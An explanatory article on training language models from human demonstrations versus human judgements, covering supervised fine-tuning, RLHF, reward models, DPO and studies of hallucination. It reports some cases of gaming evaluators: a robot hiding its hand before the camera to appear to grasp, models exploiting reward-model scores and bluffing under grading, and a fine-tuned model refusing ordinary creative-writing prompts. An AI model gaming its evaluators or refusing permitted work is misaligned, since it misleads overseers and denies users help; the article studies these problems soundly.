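# Human demonstrations and human judgements as training data for language models

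## Two kinds of human data and the tasks they suit

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn a base model into a usable assistant or agent. People contribute to post-training by writing example answers for the model to imitate and by judging answers the model has already produced. These two kinds of data suit different tasks.

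A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with anything else that would plausibly come next on a page. Jan Leike, who in 2022 headed OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend, liked to illustrate this with a request that GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. According to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, GPT-3 might well continue with "Please explain climate change to a six-year old" and then more requests like it, as a web page that lists exercises would. InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3, answered the request. Its reply, printed in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

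Newer models show the same contrast in a milder form. Lambert gives the base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained version of that model, gives a full sentence about Bush and adds the dates of his two terms. Lambert also notes that base models are becoming more flexible as their training data improves. The ability to answer questions is partly present before any post-training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions better when researchers put the question inside a suitable template, meaning surrounding text that makes an answer the likely continuation.

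OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT's post-training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and said it used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining. That proportion is now out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

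### Demonstrations and judgements

A demonstration is an example answer to a prompt, written for the model to imitate. An annotator (someone a developer pays or recruits for this work) reads the prompt and writes the answer the model should give. The developer then applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model continues learning to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but from demonstrations.

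A judgement is an annotator's verdict on answers that already exist. Usually the annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt (a comparison), but sometimes the annotator scores a single answer (a rating). Because a judgement contains no text for the model to imitate, the developer collects many judgements and uses them to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts what annotators prefer. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT used demonstrations first and judgements afterwards.

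Where a test or an answer key exists, developers can use it instead of a reward model to score answers, and this score is called a checkable reward. Test-time computation, by contrast, is the computation a finished model uses while answering, for instance to write out long reasoning first or to produce many answers and choose among them. It does not change the model's weights.

### A date and a condolence note

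A checkable task, such as "write 6 December 2026 in the form 2026-12-06", has an answer that a program or answer key can mark right or wrong. A vague task, such as "write a short note of condolence to a colleague", has no agreed correct answer, so somebody has to judge how good the result is.

When the task is to write a date in a fixed format, every competent annotator writes the same demonstration, such as 2026-12-06, so a second one adds nothing. An annotator who judges answers might compare 2026-12-06 with 2026-06-12 and pick the one with the month in the right place. If both answers are right, they are identical, and the annotator has no reason to prefer either. A one-line program could do this judging for almost no money and would never misread a digit.

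The condolence note takes more work to write. The annotator first has to decide things the prompt leaves open, such as who died, how well the two colleagues know each other, and whether to mention the office. One annotator might write, "I was so sorry to hear about your father. Please leave Thursday's meeting to us." Another might write three formal sentences that never mention work. Both notes are decent, but they share hardly any words. Each gives the model one acceptable note out of an enormous number, without indicating which features made it acceptable. In the first note, it could be the brevity or the offer about Thursday.

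Suppose instead that the annotator compares two notes written by the model. One offers "deepest condolences at this difficult time". The other is warmer and promises to cover the colleague's shifts, but it mentions a mother who was not in the prompt. The annotator may choose the second for its warmth or reject it because the model made the mother up. In its plain form, the comparison records which note the annotator chose but not the reason. Another annotator might choose differently, and no answer key could show which of them was right. Unlike the demonstration, however, the comparison provides information about the model's own output, because it marks one of two notes the model actually produced as worse. Choosing also tends to take less effort than writing, which is an instance of the general principle in Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that evaluation is easier than generation,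 with some exceptions.

### A backflip and nine Atari games

The case for training on judgements grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where people "can only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Their example was a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula over the robot's sensor readings that gives a high score exactly when the egg is well scrambled, and a rough substitute can lead to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. Movements are also hard for a person to demonstrate when the robot has many joints and a shape quite unlike a human's.

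Their method ran three processes at once. A simulated robot acted, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards behaviour that a reward model scored highly. A person compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The program kept refitting the reward model to these judgements. The researchers chose comparisons over ratings because people made comparisons more consistently. Continuing the judging during training also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the system sometimes learned in Pong to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, which led to extremely long volleys.

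In a famous result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned from about 900 human comparisons to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. The comparisons took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, so people saw only a small fraction of what it did. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand for the same trick. The robot trained on that formula also did a backflip, but a much less elegant one.

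The backflip is anecdotal evidence, since the authors supplied the feedback themselves and judged success by watching the video. Their measurements come from tasks that had a score, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the system close to what reinforcement learning achieved with the true score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. Because all of these tasks were checkable, the results show that human judgements can replace an existing score, but not how well they work on tasks that have none.

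OpenAI also reported a failure inherent in relying on human judgements, which is that evaluators can reward behaviour that only looks correct. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the evaluators rewarded it. The team fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the picture to help evaluators judge depth.

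Christiano and colleagues credit several earlier groups with applying learning from preferences to much simpler problems, and present their own advance as one of scale. A year later Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined both kinds of data in one system. They noted that a demonstrator has to understand the task and be able to do it, while a judge only has to tell a good outcome from a bad one, and that a system that purely imitates cannot get far beyond the person it imitates. But they estimated that an hour of a person's comparisons yields only a few hundred bits of information, and even that depends on the system doing varied enough things to be worth comparing.

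"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" describes a system that first imitated an expert player and then improved through reinforcement learning against a reward model. With about 1,000 human comparisons, it outperformed pure imitation in seven of nine games and surpassed human players in Pong and Enduro. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before earning any reward. Across the nine games, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

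In most of these runs, however, a program that read the game's score supplied the comparisons instead of human annotators. When the researchers used human annotators, performance was similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The finding that the two kinds of data complement each other is therefore solid for these games, but the exact savings in human time are less reliable.

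Nobody can move like the Hopper robot, but almost anyone can write the condolence note an assistant might be asked for. "People cannot demonstrate it" is therefore a weak reason to prefer judgements for that sort of task. Lambert gives a better reason for language models, which is that many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write down as an exact reward. Being hard to demonstrate and being hard to specify as a reward are separate properties, although the backflip had both. A difficult proof in a formal language is hard to demonstrate, yet a program can check it. A condolence note is easy to write, but its quality is hard to define as an exact reward.

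### Crisp, fuzzy and mixed tasks

Some researchers call checkable tasks "crisp" and vague tasks "fuzzy", following a November 2024 post by Leike on the personal blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) treat the distinction as a spectrum in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. At the crisp end, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on correct answers, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. At the fuzzy end, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. The paper's examples of fuzzy tasks are identifying objects in images and working out what a research paper implies.

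People agree on whether a photograph contains a bus, even if nobody can write down the rule they use, and a labelled answer key makes the task checkable in practice. Bowkis and colleagues class this task as fuzzy but easy to supervise. They are more worried about "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, where human judgement of the output is also systematically flawed. One of their examples is judging how much evidence several related experiments together provide about whether an AI system is safe. If annotators' errors all lean the same way, hiring more annotators will not average them out, and a model trained on their approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss.

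Disagreement and systematic error are different problems, and a vague task can have one without the other. Bowkis and colleagues class writing as easy because, they argue, people can give a reliable training signal for it. By that standard, the condolence note is vague but safe to judge. This assumes that annotators judge writing reliably, which measurement can test. Nobody seems to have a good method for the hard cases yet. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2025) that the company's researchers had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of the year.

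Tasks also vary in how checkable they are. The standard in *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI, is a program that is almost certain to catch errors and accept correct solutions. The guide's rule of thumb is that two experts who read the task description should write checks that pass the same answers, and it gives "make this game more fun" as an example of a task to reject. The date prompt nearly meets this standard, but one expert might accept "The date is 2026-12-06" while another accepts only the ten-character date.

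Most real tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. A program can confirm that a condolence note is under eighty words and spells the colleague's name correctly, but not that the note consoles. Bowkis and colleagues find the same mixture in work that seems to have clear right answers. An AI agent testing another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret the results and how to present them. A reader's comment on Leike's post extends the point to ordinary programming, where a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of decisions about structure and readability that can't be checked by tests.

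Some vague tasks eventually have a measurable result. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, gives the example of a document on company culture, which is hard to grade directly but might be judged by its effect on profit. Such measures come late and are affected by many other things. It is hard to think of one for a condolence note.

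## What theory says about learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning works through a demonstration one token at a time. The model reads the prompt and whatever the annotator has written so far, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that the token the annotator actually wrote becomes more likely. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the demonstration. The probability of the whole demonstration is a product:

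p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training should make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the loss:

loss = −( log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) )

With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

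### Covering everything annotators write

Imagine that a great many annotators answer the same prompt, and let q(y) be the share of them who write the answer y. The average loss is then −Σ q(y) log p(y), which is called the cross-entropy of q and p. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, adds and subtracts the term Σ q(y) log q(y), which splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

average loss = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

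The first part is the entropy of the annotators' answers, which measures how much the answers vary. Training the model can't change it. The second is the forward KL divergence from the annotators to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model gives every answer exactly as often as the annotators do. Minimising the SFT loss therefore means minimising the forward KL divergence. Lambert derives this for one model imitating another, but the algebra is the same when people write the answers.

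Each term in the divergence is weighted by how often annotators write that answer. If they sometimes write an answer that the model gives almost no probability, the ratio q/p and the loss both become very large. The model therefore has to spread its probability over everything annotators write, which Lambert calls "mass-covering".

Suppose 70% of annotators write a warm condolence note, 20% a stiff one and 10% a clumsy one, and each kind counts as a single answer. A model that imitates them perfectly writes the three kinds in the same proportions and has an average loss of 0.80, the lowest possible. Most bereaved colleagues would be better off with a model that writes a warm note 98% of the time and each of the other kinds 1% of the time, but its loss is 1.40, and a model that writes only warm notes has infinite loss.

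The reverse KL divergence, which Lambert calls "mode-seeking", weights each answer by how often the model gives it. For the model that writes only warm notes, it is a modest 0.36. On-policy distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs under a teacher's supervision, uses this direction. But the demonstrations don't rank the notes by quality, and no choice of divergence can supply that ranking. If 70% of annotators had written clumsy notes, a mode-seeking model would lean towards clumsiness.

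Developers can partly remedy this by discarding the clumsy notes before training, although someone then has to judge which ones are clumsy. They can also make the finished model favour its most likely continuations, which helps as long as most annotators write well. Even the 70/20/10 mixture may improve on a base model. In a 2022 interview on the TalkRL podcast, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described base models as roughly an ensemble of everyone who wrote on the internet. Fine-tuning, he said, at least narrows that range of styles towards the best in the training set.

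None of this matters for the date prompt, because good demonstrations all agree. The entropy is zero, and covering everything annotators write is the same as always being right. If one annotator in fifty swaps the month and the day, a perfect imitator will swap them in 2% of its answers. A short program can find and remove those demonstrations before training.

### Synonyms, false facts and missing counterexamples

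The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gives to the token the annotator wrote. Suppose a prompt mentions the father's death and the demonstration reads "I was so sorry to hear about your father". The model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "sad" 0.3, and later gives "father" 0.6 and "mother" 0.3. Both positions add 0.51 to the loss, although "sad" would have been fine and "mother" would have been a serious mistake. The gradient pushes down the score of every unwritten token in proportion to its current probability, so training pushes "sad" and "mother" down equally hard.

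More demonstrations reduce the problem. Over many notes, some annotators write "sad", but none write "mother" when the prompt says "father", so the model can gradually learn from the frequencies which differences are harmless and which are errors. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) considered a similar complaint, that imitation penalizes a model for phrasing a good answer differently. He found it intuitive but not very convincing, because supervised learning works well in practice.

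Goldberg gives more weight to the absence of negative examples. Demonstrations never show a wrong answer marked as wrong, so a careless demonstrator can leave the learner with a wrong rule by omitting the examples that would have ruled it out. If every condolence note in the training set offers to cover a meeting, the model may learn that such notes always contain an offer like this, and another thousand similar notes will not correct it. A learner that can try its own answer and be told it is wrong can correct the mistake, provided the feedback is truthful. This worst-case argument from learning theory shows that feedback can carry information that demonstrations lack, but not how much a typical set of demonstrations leaves out.

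### Errors that compound

During training, the model predicts each token from text that an annotator wrote, but in use it predicts from text it has produced itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Once the model makes a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes another mistake more likely.

The theory comes from teaching machines to act by example. A machine that learns only from someone who drives well gets no example of how to get back onto the road from the grass. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross and colleagues introduced a method called DAgger, in which the learner acts, an expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner is trained on those labels along with the earlier data. They tested it on steering in the racing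 game Super Tux Kart and on Super Mario Bros.

Suppose an imitator departs from the expert on a fraction ε of steps while it is still in situations the expert would reach, and its first departure spoils every step that follows. An attempt of L steps then has roughly εL²/2 bad steps, a number that grows with the square of the attempt's length. Lambert's bound for a learner corrected on its own attempts grows only in proportion to εL.

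With one slip in 10,000 steps, and ignoring constant factors, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Steps | Bad steps, imitation alone | Bad steps, corrected on own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 (all of them) | 1 |

The linear bound depends on the learner being able to recover from its mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert throughout, because the expert's advice doesn't help after a mistake that can't be undone.

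For language models, Lambert treats the bound as an analogy. The bound counts the steps on which the learner's action differs from the expert's, whereas a language model's loss compares whole distributions over tokens. A different token is often not a mistake, as when a note says "sad" instead of "sorry". A writer can also correct a slip in the next sentence, and pretraining includes a lot of imperfect text, so the training data already contains clumsy openings. The table therefore can't predict how often a 1,000-token answer goes wrong. However, models do sometimes build on their own errors. For example, a model that has invented a mother in a condolence note may well go on to praise her cooking. In a 2023 talk reported by the technology site The Decoder, Schulman listed continuing an earlier mistake among the causes of false statements by language models.

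### Demonstrations of facts the model does not know

In the same talk, Schulman argued more specifically that demonstrations can teach a model to hallucinate, meaning to produce plausible falsehoods. He pictured a model's knowledge as a graph of facts acquired in pretraining, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If a demonstration answers "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi", and that fact is in the graph, the model learns to read it off. But if the graph doesn't contain the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, a demonstration that gives it as "Solo" teaches the model to answer without the relevant fact. Both demonstrations are true, and annotators can't avoid the harmful kind because they can't see what is in the graph.

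Goldberg gave a more detailed version of the argument, limited to questions that the model has to answer from memory. When the model lacks the fact, training on a demonstrated answer may make it memorise that single answer, which is harmless but of little use, or may teach it to make things up in general. Goldberg concluded that such questions require reinforcement learning. Invented answers are usually wrong, so a model that keeps giving them will score badly over time and learn to use the facts it has learned or to abstain.

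This argument supports scoring the model's own answers, though not necessarily with human judgements, and is strongest where a correct answer exists. Goldberg suggested that another model could score each answer by comparing it with one written by an annotator. Schulman also saw a role for demonstrations, which can show a model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, while reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so. But he conceded that annotators often lack the information to verify a claim, and that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right".

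Hallucination also begins before a model is trained on demonstrations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining produces errors even when every statement in the training text is true. The proof turns a language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. Apart from small correction terms, the model's rate of false output must be at least twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so a classifier can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

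Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Goldberg had proposed a reward of this kind and warned that it was hard to get right. Goldberg's remedy, reinforcement learning, depends on how answers are scored, because the usual grading would reward bluffing.

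### Tests with known and unknown facts

One reader of Goldberg's page objected that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, the version trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than the version also trained with RLHF. Another replied that this held only for the largest model. Either way, the comparison doesn't separate demonstrations of known facts from demonstrations of unknown ones. A third reader questioned whether the graph is fixed, since fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights and might add the missing fact.

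In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts affects its accuracy. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each factual question many times with varied prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had caused almost no loss of accuracy on other questions. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the unknown facts, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen linearly with the number of them it had learned.

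The extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. On new questions whose answers the base model had reliably known, it was 96% accurate at the early stopping point and 56% accurate after 50 passes. So the model did learn the missing facts, but learning them made it forget old ones. Schulman was concerned about models bluffing about things they never knew, whereas this experiment mostly measured the loss of things the model had known.

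In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the loss with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and looked for its cause. In their main example, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained on known facts alone. They then taught the model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in, using either city-like names such as "Bergadena" or random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If practice at answering without knowledge caused the loss, both kinds of name should have reduced accuracy equally. At a million facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the random identifiers reduced it by at most 4.

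Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. They largely prevented this by penalizing the model for drifting from the predictions of a frozen copy, saved after one pass over known facts. The penalty reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. With Alpaca, a set of ordinary instruction-following demonstrations, the same penalty reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. These results are good evidence against the bluffing explanation for forgotten facts, but they leave open whether demonstrations also teach a model to bluff on questions it could never answer.

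Schulman's account does better on those questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Kang and colleagues, which found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in their training data were answered. If those examples had confident answers, the models would answer confidently too.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, extended the test to realistic, long-form demonstrations. They split each demonstration into separate claims and tested a small base model, Qwen 3 4B, on every factual claim. A claim counted as known if the model could recall it when the question was worded in several different ways. They then had another model rewrite the demonstrations to contain chosen shares of known and unknown claims. The three training sets used the same prompts, and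 each had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The researchers asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people and used an automated fact-checker to count the claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Known share of factual claims in demonstrations | Refusals, of 500 | Supported claims | Supported share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |

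Every training set contained the same number of refusals, but only the model whose other demonstrations stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse often. This fits Schulman's explanation well. It also weakens Goldberg's claim that reinforcement learning is required, since demonstrations alone changed when the model declined to answer. But the demonstrations had to be fitted to that particular model, which no annotator could have done unaided. Removing half of the unknown material had almost no effect. The evidence comes from one small model and one dataset, and the fully known demonstrations also contained more claims each, which the researchers did not control for.

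Later training stages can have a similar effect. Becker and colleagues checked the published versions of Olmo 3, an open model. The share of its biography claims that were supported rose from 31% after SFT to 46% after training on comparisons and 52% after training with checkable rewards. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then 229. These stages also changed many other things, so the figures can't isolate the benefit of feedback.

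Fitting demonstrations to the model's knowledge had a drawback on vague tasks too. In their main experiment, Becker and colleagues gave the resulting model 541 prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. It refused 30 of them, mostly requests for creative writing.

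## What theory says about learning from judgements

A reward model has to turn choices between pairs of answers into a score for any answer, including ones no annotator has seen. Developers usually base it on a statistical model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From a comparison to a score

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y). The chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

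P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

When two answers have equal scores, each is preferred half the time. The higher-scoring answer is preferred 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3.

The reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers often build it from the model they have just fine-tuned on demonstrations, by adding a layer that outputs a single number. Training then makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If the annotator preferred the answer y_w and rejected y_l, the loss is

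loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

A reward model has a loss of 0.31 if it scores the preferred note 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores that note 1 point lower.

Only the gaps between scores matter, so the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predictions, so a condolence note that scores 3 for one prompt isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 1 for another. The choice of pairs also matters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn only coarse distinctions, such as a preferred format, and miss subtler ones about truthfulness. If the two answers are too similar, the labels become noisy and expensive.

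### Three condolence notes

In the reinforcement learning stage, training for the highest score alone would be risky. The reward model has seen only a limited range of answers, and its scores for anything very different are guesses, which a model under strong pressure to score well will exploit. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The goal is to maximise

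average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over answers that π writes, and β sets the price of moving away. This is the reverse KL divergence, so the new model can cheaply drop answers that the starting model used to give, but it pays heavily for adopting answers that the starting model almost never gave.

For any single prompt, this problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

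Each answer's new probability is its starting probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model always writes one of three condolence notes. It writes a stiff one 50% of the time, a plain one 30% of the time and a warm one 20% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

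| Note | Starting probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Plain | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Warm | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives new probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving β squares the multipliers, so the warm note's multiplier rises to 54.6 and its probability to about 0.80.

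The penalty explains why the model with β = 1 doesn't always write the warm note. Always writing it would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39, which is less than the 0.70 the unchanged starting model earns. The mixture in the table earns 1.03, the highest total possible.

Training on judgements can make a rare good answer the usual one, but only by multiplying the probability that answer had in the starting model. If the starting model wrote the warm note once in 10,000 attempts, the same reward with β = 1 would raise that to about once in 2,000. This is one reason to begin with demonstrations, which can make good answers common enough for training on judgements to reinforce them, as in Montezuma's Revenge, where comparisons alone achieved nothing.

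Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because there are too many possible answers to sum over. Developers instead approximate the solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples answers, scores them and adjusts the weights slightly. This works, but it takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

### Skipping the reward model

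A simpler method comes from reading the exact solution backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took logarithms and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. In the example of the three notes, with β = 1, the warm note rose from 0.20 to 0.53, a log ratio of 0.97, and the stiff note fell from 0.50 to 0.18, a log ratio of −1.03. The difference between these log ratios is 2, which equals the difference between the notes' original rewards.

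So any language model, compared with the model it started from, already defines a reward function. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits that function to the comparisons:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with the language model's own log ratios in place of the scores. The developer trains one network on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling new answers during training. Each step pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, and pushes harder when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO for summarising, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment.

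The rejected answer provides an example marked as worse, which Goldberg found missing from demonstrations. But it is marked as worse only relative to the preferred answer. DPO's loss depends on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) lists this among the problems researchers commonly observe.

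### Why fit a reward model at all?

If DPO solves the same problem in one step, it is odd that the two-step procedure often works better. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain the puzzle using the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory that processing a dataset can't add information to it. Fitting a reward model to annotators' comparisons can therefore lose information about their preferences but can't add any, and the answers that the language model writes later contain no new human opinions.

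DPO and similar methods are called "offline" because the model trains on a fixed set of comparisons. The two-step procedure is called "online" because the model generates new answers during training and the reward model scores them.

They prove that the two routes lead to the same model under ideal conditions. The proof assumes that the available reward functions are exactly the log-probabilities that the available language models give to answers. It also assumes that training always finds the best fit, and it replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that the starting model drops out of the formula. The offline route finds the language model π̂ whose log-probabilities best explain the comparisons. The online route fits a reward model to the same comparisons from the same set of functions, so it finds r̂ = log π̂. Reinforcement learning then produces a model whose probabilities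 are proportional to exp(r̂), which equals π̂. A companion theorem gives the same result for DPO with a starting model, as long as the ideal solutions are among the models that training can reach.

To see whether this holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained small open models from the Pythia family to summarise forum posts, with about 93,000 human comparisons. They used the DPO loss for both routes, so that only the training data differed. The offline models trained on the human comparisons. For the online models, the researchers fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and took the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the finished models' summaries with human-written ones. The later conference version, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2026), gives the share of comparisons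 each model won:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the demonstration model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training scored about 6 points higher than offline training with the same number of weight updates. After the smaller model had trained on every comparison, an online round with no new human data added almost 10 points, while a second offline pass added only 2.5.

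The win rates depend on GPT-4o's judgements, but the online models also did better on the training objective itself, which the researchers could estimate without GPT-4o. The size of the advantage is less certain. In the 2025 version, it stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of comparison data, compared with 6 points in the table.

### Explanations that fell short

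Swamy and colleagues find it incomplete to explain this by saying that a model learns more from feedback on its own answers than on someone else's, because the feedback comes from a reward model trained only on the original comparisons. In principle, one could compute the best model for a given reward without sampling any answers.

Other researchers had argued that offline methods don't keep the model close enough to its starting point. This probably contributes to the gap between offline and online methods, but in earlier studies an explicit KL penalty didn't make DPO perform as well as online methods, and SimPO, an offline method with no such penalty, performs well. In the summarisation experiments, both routes also used the same form of regularisation.

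The researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for the online stage, and the win rate hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that the extra samples, though redundant, help by making the training problem easier to solve, as extra clues speed up a Sudoku whose solution the original clues already determine. If that were the reason, more samples should have helped more.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data than language models do. To test this, the researchers replaced the human comparisons with a much narrower set, in which one model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o picked the better summary in each pair. An online round still improved the offline DPO model.

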